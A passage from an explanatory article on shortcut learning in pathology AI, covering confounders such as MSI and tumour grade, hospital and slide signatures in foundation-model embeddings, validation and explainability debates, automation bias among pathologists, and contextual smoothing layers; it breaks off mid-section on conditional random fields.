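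The Warwick researchers tested for such substitutes with stratified evaluation, measuring accuracy within subgroups of patients who shared the same value of a suspected confounder, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. If every tumour in a subgroup has MSI, signs of MSI cannot help separate tumours with a BRAF mutation from those without. Accuracy fell substantially within these subgroups.

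### A stratified test, worked through

In an invented set of 200 tumours, 100 have MSI. BRAF is mutated in 90 of the tumours with MSI and in 10 of those without. A network has learned to detect MSI, though imperfectly. It outputs "mutated" for 90% of the tumours with MSI and 10% of those without, regardless of their BRAF status.

| Tumours | Mutated and flagged | Unmutated but flagged | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
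|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 with MSI | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 100 without MSI | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Within each stratum, the network flags mutated and unmutated tumours at the same rate, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, no better than guessing. It would also score 0.50 overall at a hospital where half the tumours in each stratum had the mutation.

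Plain accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. It stays at 0.82 in both strata because most tumours in each stratum have the same label, and always giving that label would score 0.90. Accuracy over the whole set is a weighted average of the accuracies in the strata, so it can't be high overall and low in every stratum. A stratified test needs a measure that doesn't reward guessing the more common label, such as balanced accuracy or AUC.

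Results from real networks are rarely this clear. A network whose AUC dropped from 0.85 overall to 0.70 within each stratum would still be using some information other than MSI. That information might be an effect of the mutation itself or come from a second confounder, such as tumour grade. Small strata also make the results noisy. In the table, changing the prediction for one unmutated tumour with MSI would change the balanced accuracy of the MSI stratum by 0.05.

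A drop can also occur because comparing only high-grade tumours removes some of the genuine evidence. If a mutation makes tumours more aggressive, a high grade is partly an effect of that mutation. But other mutations can also lead to a high grade, so a network that relied on grade alone would still not be detecting this particular mutation.

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, give a real example of poor performance on a subgroup despite good average performance. Their images came from nonlinear microscopy, a laser-based technique, rather than stained slides. They labelled a patch "tumour" if it contained at least one tumour pixel. Tumour patches tended to be full of tissue, while the others were mostly empty background, so the amount of tissue predicted the label.

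Their network had a balanced accuracy of 93.5%. The researchers then divided the patches into four groups by label and by whether tissue covered at least 3% of the patch. In the worst group, accuracy was only 48.9%. When the researchers chose among versions of the network by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.5%. A training method that gives more influence to balanced batches of patches raised it to 76.4%, but reduced balanced accuracy to 88.6%.

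### Tumour grade as a baseline

The Warwick study also compared the networks with tumour grade alone as a predictor. For certain markers, the networks scored just over 80%, while grade scored around 75%. If guessing would score 50% on this measure, grade alone provides roughly five-sixths of the networks' advantage over guessing. Pathologists already assign a grade, so obtaining this information requires no extra work.

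Similar scores don't prove that the networks relied on grade, since two predictors can be right about different tumours. A more direct test would combine grade with the network's output and check whether the combination predicts the marker better than grade alone. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues that a model that adds no information beyond grade has merely "automated a shortcut". The researchers see uses for the technology in research, screening and triage, but advise against treating current models as replacements for molecular tests.

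Shahamatdar and colleagues, in *Deceptive learning in histopathology* (2024), had earlier reached a similar conclusion about lung cancer. They trained networks to distinguish tumours with mutations in the KRAS gene from those with mutations in the EGFR gene. The networks did so by recognising the tumours' histological subtypes, which are associated with the two mutations. The networks failed on regions isolated by laser microdissection, a technique for cutting chosen cells out of a section.

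The same researchers found that networks learned sound strategies for two other tasks, detecting tumour and identifying the tissue in which a tumour had originated. This may be because tumours and tissue types look distinctive, so the most useful visual features are also the proper evidence. A mutation may have only faint effects on the tissue, or none, in which case an associated subtype is much easier to learn. Evidence that networks use substitutes for one kind of label therefore doesn't necessarily apply to others.

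### Confounders that nobody has recorded

Stratification works only for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DECAT, that needs no such record. It tests whether the relationship between a model's embeddings and the label remains stable when the mix of patients changes. For example, if a model predicts a mutation by recognising the type of cancer, its predictions should be less stable when the proportions of different cancers change.

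To create a strong change, the researchers compare an ordinary group of patients with a group selected for extreme values. For a yes-or-no label, the extreme group comes from the 10% of patients the model scores highest. DECAT then compares the instability with what random relabelling of the groups would produce. It can return "indeterminate" if the evidence is too weak.

In simulations with a known confounder and a moderate or strong signal, DECAT correctly identified the confounding in 58–83% of cases for some types of model, but only 23–45% for others. The researchers also applied it to 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer from the TCGA archive. It detected confounding by cancer type that the AUC had not revealed, and stratifying by cancer type confirmed this. DECAT does not show what the confounder is, so someone still has to work that out.

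### How a hospital becomes readable in an embedding

Laboratories differ in how long they fix tissue, how thickly they cut it, and which dyes and scanners they use. Each difference slightly alters the pixels across many slides from the same laboratory. Pathology foundation models are commonly trained to give similar embeddings to two altered crops of the same image. Both crops share the same dyes and scanner, so encoding these properties helps the network match the crops, unless the alterations hide the shared colours and textures well enough.

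Researchers can test for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the hospital from the embeddings while the encoder stays unchanged. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) applied this test to 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 lymph node patches. The probe gave each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Its balanced accuracy was 0.93–0.99 for separating tumour from normal tissue and 0.91–1.00 for identifying the hospital.

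The probe also identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 when it used DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. So an encoder can pick up these traces without being trained on pathology slides, although some of the pathology encoders recorded them more clearly.

### Whether tissue or hospital determines similarity

An embedding can contain both kinds of information without causing trouble. The risk is greater when patches from the same hospital resemble each other more than patches of the same tissue do. PathoROB, a public benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, measures this with a Robustness Index. For each patch, it looks at a fixed number of nearest neighbours and counts two kinds:

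- neighbours with the same tissue label but from another hospital (SO, for "same" and "other");
- neighbours with another tissue label but from the same hospital (OS).

The index is the proportion of SO neighbours among the two kinds, pooled over all patches:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_i \text{SO}_i}{\sum_i (\text{SO}_i + \text{OS}_i)}$$

The score runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where tissue does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for differences between hospitals did not fully prevent losses in performance.

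Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in this index. Most of a patch's nearest neighbours share both its tissue label and its hospital, and the index excludes them. In the lymph node test, this left only 10–46% of patches, depending on the encoder, with any usable neighbour among their nearest 11. Each encoder's score was therefore based on a different set of patches.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each kind. If $d_{\text{SO}}$ and $d_{\text{OS}}$ are the average distances to them, the margin for a patch is

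$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}.$$

If the matching tissue from other hospitals is at a distance of 0.2 and the non-matching tissue from the same hospital is at 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20. If the distances are reversed, it is −0.20. The table gives results for five of the pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B.

| Encoder | Balanced accuracy for hospital | Robustness Index | Median CRoMa | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
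|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.990 | 0.375 | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 1.000 | 0.009 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Hibou-L | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Thirteen of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median, meaning that the typical patch was closer to matching tissue from another hospital than to non-matching tissue from its own. Virchow2 tied for the highest median, but about one in eight of its patches was still no closer to the matching tissue. For Hibou-L, the non-matching tissue was typically about 2.6 times closer than the matching tissue.

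A low margin doesn't prevent accurate classification when the training set includes many examples of both labels from each hospital. With UNI, the probe separated tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues' most accurate metastasis detector also used UNI.

The margin also depends on the data. On patches from TCGA, only one of the 20 encoders had a negative median, and on a third benchmark none did. The order of the encoders was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88–0.92 between benchmarks. However, CRoMa adds little to the simple hospital probe for ranking encoders, because the two rankings were almost exact opposites (a correlation of −0.94). Its main advantage is that it scores each patch separately, so researchers can identify the most vulnerable ones.

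Grisi and colleagues extended the test to four encoders that summarise whole slides, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. The probe identified the hospital almost perfectly for all four, and only PRISM had a positive median margin. On a larger set with labels for six grade groups, all four median margins were negative, but the sets differed in too many ways to attribute the change to the finer labels.

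### When a classifier uses the hospital

Researchers can turn a readable trace into a shortcut by making it predictive of the tissue label. In PathoROB's procedure, they train a simple classifier on the embeddings several times, each time with a stronger correlation between hospital and tissue label. The correlation ranges from none to complete, where one hospital might supply all the tumour patches and another all the normal ones. They then measure how much of the classifier's original advantage over guessing is lost as the correlation grows.

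Performance declined less for encoders with a higher median CRoMa. On new patches from the training hospitals, the rank correlation between this margin and preserved performance was 0.88–0.93, depending on the benchmark. On patches from other hospitals it was 0.64–0.85, probably because these patches differed in other ways too. When the test biopsies came from the training hospitals, the average loss for the whole-slide encoders ranged from 6.5% for MOOZY to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath.

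This experiment provides much better evidence of shortcut learning than the probe alone, because the researchers changed the correlation and the classifier's performance changed with it. It shows what a classifier will do if its training data make the hospital informative, but not how often ordinary training sets do so. Hospitals can also differ in scanner, stain, tissue preparation and patients, and the experiment doesn't identify which of these the classifier used.

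### Slides from a single hospital

Individual slides also have recognisable signatures. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* contains 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same hospital. Pathologist-verified annotations label the patches as benign or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders and could identify a patch's slide from its embedding 81–90% of the time, against 11% by chance. Converting the patches to greyscale did not remove the signature, so it must lie partly in texture, image compression or tissue structure.

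They also trained classifiers to predict the Gleason pattern. Accuracy was 72–80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47–60% when the classifiers trained on eight slides and predicted the ninth. The paper reports a gap of 20.2 percentage points for Virchow2, but the accuracies it lists for that model, 71.8% and 47.2%, are 24.6 points apart. With that correction, the gaps range from 20 to 27 points.

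Part of the gaps that Ebbert and Della Corte attribute to slide-specific signatures has a simpler cause: the mix of patterns varies between slides, from 15% pattern 4 on one to 74% on another. A classifier trained on patches from the same slide can learn which pattern is most common there. By the paper's patch counts, always choosing each slide's most common pattern would score an average of 55%. For a new slide, the classifier has no training patches to learn this from, and always answering "pattern 4", the most common label overall, would score 46%. So about 9 points of the gap could arise without any trace of the laboratory. Four of the seven encoders scored less than 2 points above this 46% on new slides.

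A slide's signature is also partly biological, because each slide here comes from a different patient. Nearby patches may show parts of the same gland or tumour, which resemble each other for biological reasons. One encoder, HistoEncoder, had the clearest slide signature (90%) but also the best accuracy on new slides (60%). It was the only one trained specifically on prostate tissue and the only one given the larger patches, so either could explain its accuracy. Still, its result shows that a readable signature doesn't necessarily make an encoder less accurate than its rivals.

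Slide and patient signatures make careless testing misleading. If patches from one patient appear in both the training and test sets, a network can recognise the patient and repeat that patient's label. Ebbert and Della Corte cite earlier work in which this inflated performance estimates by up to 41%. The usual precaution, putting all of a patient's slides in the same set, prevents a network from benefiting from the patient's signature. The network can still benefit from a hospital's signature if both sets include slides from that hospital.

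### A readable stain that classifiers did not measurably use

Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) examined whether networks used stain as a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*. The networks had to decide whether glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from patients with lupus had proliferative lesions, in which cells multiply abnormally. The dataset had 9,674 patches from three medical centres and four stains: haematoxylin and eosin, PAS, Jones and trichrome.

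A network trained only to identify the stain was almost perfect, as one would expect with such different colours. The researchers then built networks with shared features and two outputs, or heads, one for the lesion and one for the stain. They trained both together on a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mu_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lesion}} + \mu_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stain}},$$

and varied the weight $\mu_2$. A positive weight rewards the network for identifying the stain, zero leaves the stain head untrained, and a negative weight penalises correct answers about the stain. If the lesion head relied on stain, its performance should improve when the features emphasise stain and worsen when they suppress it.

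Changing the weight strongly affected the stain head but did not significantly change the accuracy, AUC or F1 score for lesions. Daouk and colleagues conclude that the networks made no measurable use of stain as a shortcut. However, a strongly negative weight raised a measure of uncertainty in the lesion predictions from about 0.06 to 0.5.

The negative result is informative, but the lesion head could still have used the stain. Under the strongest penalty, the stain head scored well below chance. A head with no information about the stain would be right about a quarter of the time. To score lower, the stain head must have used information about the stain to predict the wrong one, so the shared features still contained that information.

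The researchers also tried a gentler approach that rewarded the stain head for giving all four stains similar probabilities. This approach needs no stain labels, and it kept the stain head at chance without affecting lesion performance or raising uncertainty. However, the head can give similar probabilities without using the shared features, so those features may still contain information about the stain. Training a new probe on the finished features would show whether they do.

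The dataset's composition may explain the result better than any property of the networks. Each of the four stains contributed between 23% and 28% of the patches. Kidney pathologists routinely examine the same biopsy in several stains, so proliferative lesions were probably about as common in one stain as in another, and the stain would have been little help in identifying them. Daouk and colleagues also credit the variety of their data. They could test this explanation by repeating the experiment on a subset in which most proliferative lesions had one stain and most other glomeruli had another, as PathoROB does with hospitals.

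## Whether the reasons matter when the answer is right

A hospital buys a classifier for its labels, and a label reached through a shortcut can still be correct. The main reason to care how the classifier reached it is reliability, meaning how often it will be right about new patients. The argument has four premises:

1. The correct label rests on a relation between a piece of tissue and its surroundings.
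2. The classifier's output does not depend on that relation.
3. In the test data, the local appearance of the tissue tracks the relation, so the classifier scores well.
4. In some patients, the appearance and the relation come apart.

Therefore the classifier's accuracy falls for those patients, and its test score gives no warning.

Pathologists call a lesion that looks like another one a mimic. Plugs of tumour in lymph vessels, for instance, can mimic DCIS. Suppose a classifier is right about 98% of typical cases but only 20% of mimics, because the local appearance of a mimic points to the wrong label. If mimics make up a share $m$ of all cases, the overall accuracy is

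$$A(m) = 0.98\,(1 - m) + 0.20\,m = 0.98 - 0.78\,m.$$

| Share of mimics | Errors on typical cases, per 1,000 cases | Errors on mimics, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| 5% | 19 | 40 | 94.1% |
| 30% | 14 | 240 | 74.6% |

A developer whose test slides include 5% mimics will report an accuracy of 94.1%. A referral centre that receives other hospitals' difficult cases might have 30% mimics, and would get 74.6% from the same classifier. The developer's average score gives no warning that two-thirds of the errors come from mimics, but researchers could discover this by marking the mimics in the test set and scoring them separately.

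The argument also does not show that the classifier is worse than the alternative. A pathologist who was right about 90% of both kinds of case would be less accurate overall than the classifier unless mimics made up more than about 10% of cases.

High average scores sometimes hide errors like these, as the drops in accuracy within subgroups and the false alarms from foreign tissue showed. But the argument applies to a particular classifier only if all four premises hold for it, and each is open to objection.

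### Criteria that are partly convention

One could argue that a spatial relation defines a label only because pathologists agreed to draw the line there. Their disagreements lend this some support. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to grade 115 biopsies of the larynx, from normal tissue through two grades of dysplasia (precancerous change) to invasive carcinoma. Without AI, agreement between pairs of pathologists averaged 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the line is only a convention, a classifier that draws it elsewhere may not harm patients.

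This is more plausible for some diagnoses than for others. The 2 mm threshold between atypical ductal hyperplasia and low-grade DCIS is largely a convention, and a slightly different figure might work as well. Whether tumour cells have broken through the basement membrane is a physical fact, even when pathologists disagree about it, and it affects whether the tumour can spread. Conventions can also matter to patients, because doctors use them to choose treatments. If a convention is poor, the remedy is to test classifiers against something better, such as patients' outcomes.

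The objection is also a problem for those who care only about accuracy. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, argue that patients have no reason to care how a program finds cancer cells, because the task is "factually black or white". But to the extent that a label is a convention, a high score means only that the classifier agrees with the experts who labelled the test slides.

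### Local cues that carry the context

The second premise is that the output does not depend on the relation. But a relation can leave traces inside a single patch, such as altered stroma near invasive cancer or lobular cells in single file. A classifier that responds to these traces depends on the relation indirectly, even if it never compares the positions of two patches.

This defence has to be made separately for each diagnosis. A trace can safely substitute for the relation itself only if it is nearly always present when the relation holds and absent when it does not. Scarred, inflamed stroma, for example, can result from an earlier biopsy as well as from invasion. Other relations, such as the extent of a lesion, may leave no trace in any single patch.

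### Aggressive tumours that had not spread

The link between appearance and label often reflects real biology, though the third premise may make it sound like an accident of the test data. Aggressive-looking tumours spread more often, so a classifier that learned this would be using a relationship that holds in every hospital.

Predictions based on indirect evidence can be less accurate on new patients than on archived cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used slides of the primary tumour to predict whether lung cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The nodes were not on the slides, so the model could use only indirect evidence. Its AUC was 0.975 on 88 archived cases and 0.849 on 386 consecutive new patients. Among the new patients, it missed 8 of the 86 whose cancer had spread to the nodes and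 wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the other 300.

| Tumour type, among patients without spread | Wrongly predicted to have spread |
|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma in situ or minimally invasive | 4 of 107 (4%) |
| Invasive adenocarcinoma | 62 of 151 (41%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Other or unrecorded | 11 of 14 (79%) |

False alarms were also common among tumours with other high-risk features. The researchers consider this consistent with a model that responds to aggressive features, which do not always mean that a tumour has spread. They did not alter any images, so they have not shown which features the model used.

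The figures follow the pattern of the invented example. The model correctly classified 68% of all patients without spread, but only 53% of those whose tumours were more advanced than in situ or minimally invasive. A hospital that saw few early tumours would therefore have a much higher rate of false alarms. More aggressive tumours are more likely to spread, but many individual patients are exceptions.

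### How many mimics a prospective study contains

The most practical objection to the argument is that a large enough trial in ordinary patients will include the mimics, and the same study supports it. Guo and colleagues ran their model on 1,357 consecutive patients without retraining it, which exposed its weakness in predicting spread without anyone needing to explain how the model worked. The model's performance did not drop comparably on the other ten tasks. For separating benign from malignant biopsies, the AUC was 0.992, compared with 0.970 in the earlier test.

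However, a prospective study includes mimics only as often as they occur. The biopsy part of the study had 250 patients. A sample of that size has an 8% chance of including no cases of a mimic that occurs in 1 in 100 patients, and a 78% chance of including none of a mimic that occurs in 1 in 1,000.

This matters because Guo and colleagues suggest that a biopsy the model confidently labels malignant could skip review by a second pathologist. The model labelled 172 biopsies this way and was right every time, so the paper reports a precision of 1.000, with a 95% interval from 1.000 to 1.000. The interval has no width because it comes from resampling the same patients, none of whom had a false alarm. Only benign biopsies can cause false alarms, and with none among just 71, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. On frozen sections, which pathologists read during surgery, the model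 confidently labelled 2 of 31 benign cases malignant.

All of these patients also came from one hospital, which had contributed slides to the model's training. On archived slides from two other hospitals, the AUC for telling primary lung tumours from metastases was 0.09 and 0.12 lower than in the internal test. Prospective validation can therefore answer the argument about common mimics at the hospitals tested, but not about rare mimics or hospitals with a different mix of patients.

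### The case for validated accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine often fails the standard that critics set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it puts patients at risk.

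London sets a demanding standard for testing. Hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks it has been tested on. Developers should test it on varied data, look for the conditions in which it fails, and compare it with usual care in prospective trials. Audits should continue after hospitals start using it.

London gives the example of a network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. London argues that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, though critics saw it as a dangerous mistake, and that it would be wrong only as a guide to who needs that care. Similarly, a classifier validated for finding invasive cancer anywhere in a specimen may be unsuitable for judging a particular nest of cells.

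Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related view called computational reliabilism. They hold that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability includes validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the record of earlier successes and failures. Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

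Reliabilists judge a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it, and philosophers have long asked them how broadly to define that process. The invented classifier is 94.1% reliable as a process for labelling the developer's slides, but 20% reliable as one for labelling mimics. A patient with a mimic needs the 20% figure, and validators can calculate it only if they know which cases to group together.

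Knowing a classifier's reasons can help validators choose test slides. If they know that a network cannot access the positions of patches, they can collect pairs of slides with similar tissue in different arrangements. If they know that it responds to tumour grade, they can collect high-grade tumours without the mutation it is supposed to detect. This use of reasons is compatible with London's view, because validators still judge the classifier by its accuracy on those slides.

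### Interpretable models and explanations of single cases

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models designed to be understandable. An explanation produced afterwards is, in Rudin's view, a separate, simpler account of the model that misleads wherever the two differ. If they never differed, the original model would be unnecessary. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that an understandable model must be less accurate. Rudin and collaborators have built networks that compare parts of a new image with examples from the training set, so a user can see which resemblances led to the label.

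In pathology, such a network might show that it labelled a duct "DCIS" because its cells resembled those in an earlier case of DCIS. A pathologist could then see that the comparison did not include the duct wall, although the design wouldn't make the network use the wall. How much this helps depends on whether people can interpret the comparison, since two patches can resemble each other in their stain as well as their cells.

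Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods can justify trust in a single prediction. A heat map does not show which feature of a region mattered, so users tend to assume it was the one they would have chosen. The researchers see more value in using explanations to audit a model over many cases, and they regard thorough validation as the better safeguard for patients. The marker-pen experiment described earlier supports their doubt, because the maps highlighted metastases that had no effect on the output. Rudin objects to explaining opaque models afterwards for much the same reason, so the experiment is weaker evidence against her position.

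A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Much therefore depends on the person supervising the system.

### Whether a pathologist would catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Guo and colleagues measured it in a trial in which eight pathologists each read 658 cases once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. But the AI's label was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the final diagnosis matched the wrong label in 93 of those (77.5%).

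This shows less deference than it seems to, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Pathologists had been right unaided in only 34 of the 120 readings, and they switched to the AI's wrong label in 12 of those (35%). The 120 readings must have come from 15 cases, each read by eight people, and most of these cases were difficult for pathologists too. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a person and a program might do best together if they make different mistakes. Here the pathologists seldom corrected the program's mistakes, and the AI alone was right 97.7% of the time, more often than the pathologists it assisted.

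Spatial mimics could be different, because a pathologist may easily see a broken duct wall that a classifier ignores, and so would more often start from the right answer. The 35% would then be the more relevant figure, though 34 readings are too few to estimate it well.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, even though the average estimate moved closer to the truth with AI.

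The 38 new errors are about 7% of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so this figure is not comparable with the 35%. Some of them might also have occurred without AI, because people don't give exactly the same estimate twice. A ten-second countdown made such errors larger but not more frequent. They were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it.

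The larynx study is the most relevant to the errors discussed here because its model used attention pooling. The pathologists missed invasive carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings with AI, down from about 54 without AI. The model had also missed the carcinoma in 19 of those 35 readings, and in five of the 19 the pathologist had recognised it without AI. One of the slides showed an invasive carcinoma beneath a normal surface layer. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues did not test whether this unusual arrangement misled the model.

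All the carcinomas missed by both the model and the pathologists had a low confidence score on the screen, but less experienced pathologists followed the model anyway. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for such cases. It could catch errors where the model gives two labels similar scores, but it would be less useful for spatial mimics, because a classifier that ignores the duct wall will give the same cells the same confidence score whether the wall is intact or broken.

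In *iSight* (2026), pathologists interpreting protein stains adopted the AI's suggestion 21–34% of the time when they disagreed with it, depending on the question, but the results do not separate right suggestions from wrong ones. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than in the lung trial.

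Users may also defer to a tool more over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the tool was usually right or had stopped checking as carefully.

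Chatzistamou (2026), in *The Most Important AI Skill?*, points out that the better a system becomes, the easier it is to stop questioning it. A classifier whose average accuracy improves could therefore become more dangerous for patients with mimics. As an invented example, suppose an early version mislabels 80% of mimics and pathologists accept 30% of its wrong labels. Then 24% of patients with mimics get a wrong diagnosis this way. If a new version improves only on typical cases, but pathologists trust it more and accept 80% of its wrong labels, the figure rises to 64%.

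Supervision would work better if errors were quick to check. Hart (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, argues that a tool should point to a precise location, because a pathologist can check a suspicious spot much faster than a bare "71% probability of cancer". But pointing to the malignant cells would not be enough for a spatial mimic, because the decisive evidence may lie outside the spot. Pointing to a location also doesn't help when the tool misses a lesion and marks nothing.

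Ordinary clinical studies may not reveal the AI errors that supervising pathologists miss. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, studied AI in three English hospital centres. In one phase, pathologists made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's output, and changed their diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases. Five of the changes could have affected treatment. But the reference standard was the pathologist's final diagnosis, made with the AI's help, so an error that both made would count as a correct result.

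The pathologists in that study valued negative AI results most. In the earlier phase, when they read cases before seeing the AI's output, only 77–83% of those results agreed with the final diagnosis. Most of the disagreements concerned a borderline category with no clear criteria, so they were not necessarily missed cancers. In the later phase, when pathologists saw the AI's output from the start, agreement rose to 87–100%. The mix of cases may explain the difference, but so could pathologists following the AI.

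### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The dispute about accuracy depends partly on whether a classifier's reasons predict its errors better than its test score does. Researchers could measure how much the outputs of several classifiers with similar scores change when the relevant relation changes but the local tissue does not. They could then test the classifiers on mimics from new hospitals. If those that responded to the relation did better, the reasons would provide information that the score lacked. If ordinary validation on varied data predicted the results equally well, London's standard would suffice without a separate test of reasons.

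Such a study would have to seek out mimics. Estimating an accuracy near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 cases of the mimic. If the mimic occurs once in 100 patients, finding that many cases would take about 14,000 consecutive patients.

A second experiment could test supervision and explanations together. It would use mimics that pathologists usually diagnose correctly on their own, with reference labels from experts who had not seen the AI's output. It would randomly assign pathologists to work with an opaque classifier, the same classifier with heat maps, or an equally accurate interpretable one. The main measure would be how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the classifier's wrong label. The results would support Rudin's position if these errors were least common with the interpretable model, and Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts if heat maps did not reduce them.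 The experiment should also count how often pathologists reject correct labels. Otherwise, a design that only made them distrust the AI would look safer than it was.

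## Model layers that add surrounding tissue to a local prediction

When a classifier labels cells or patches without using the surrounding tissue, developers can add a contextual layer that brings this tissue into the prediction. Some contextual layers adjust the local classifier's labels. Others give the classifier a wider view of the slide or combine the embeddings of patches from across it. These layers help when the surrounding tissue usually indicates the right label, but they can turn a correct prediction into an error when it suggests the wrong one.

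### How smoothing can erase a metastasis

The simplest contextual layer adjusts each patch's tumour probability using the probabilities of its neighbours. It can do this with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are positive when the probability $p$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Suppose a patch has a tumour probability of 0.6, its eight neighbours each have 0.1, and the layer adds the neighbours' log-odds with a weight of 0.1:

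$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1 \times 8 \times \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.41 - 1.76 = -1.35$$

This corresponds to a probability of 0.21, so the patch's label changes from tumour to normal. The change is correct if the patch was a false alarm, but wrong if it contained a tiny metastasis. The layer receives the same nine numbers in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, whatever weight is chosen.

Slightly larger metastases are also at risk. The table shows the same rule applied to square blocks of tumour patches. Each tumour patch has a probability of 0.6, and the patches around the block have a probability of 0.1.

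| Block of tumour patches | Patch | Neighbours with tumour | Probability after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | The only one | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 × 2 | Each one | 3 | 0.36 |
| 3 × 3 | Corner | 3 | 0.36 |
| 3 × 3 | Middle of a side | 5 | 0.49 |
| 3 × 3 | Centre | 8 | 0.67 |

With patches 112 µm wide, a metastasis 0.22 mm across would disappear and one 0.34 mm across would shrink to its central patch. A more confident local classifier would avoid this, since a lone patch that starts above about 0.85 stays above 0.5. A smaller weight may not help, because any weight above 0.023 still changes the label of the lone patch that starts at 0.6.

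Patch accuracy is a poor measure for choosing how much weight to give surrounding tissue. On a lymph node slide with around 10,000 patches, a layer that removes 20 false alarms and the correct detection of one single-patch metastasis improves patch accuracy, but a pathologist who relied on the result would miss the cancer. Developers can check for this by measuring recall separately for the smallest lesions.

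### Conditional random fields

A conditional random field (CRF) chooses the labels of many cells or patches together. It gives every possible combination of labels a score, traditionally called an energy, with a term for each cell and a term for each neighbouring pair:

$$E(y \mid x) = \sum_i \Phi(x_i, y_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi(y_i, y_j), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{E(y \mid x)}}{Z}$$

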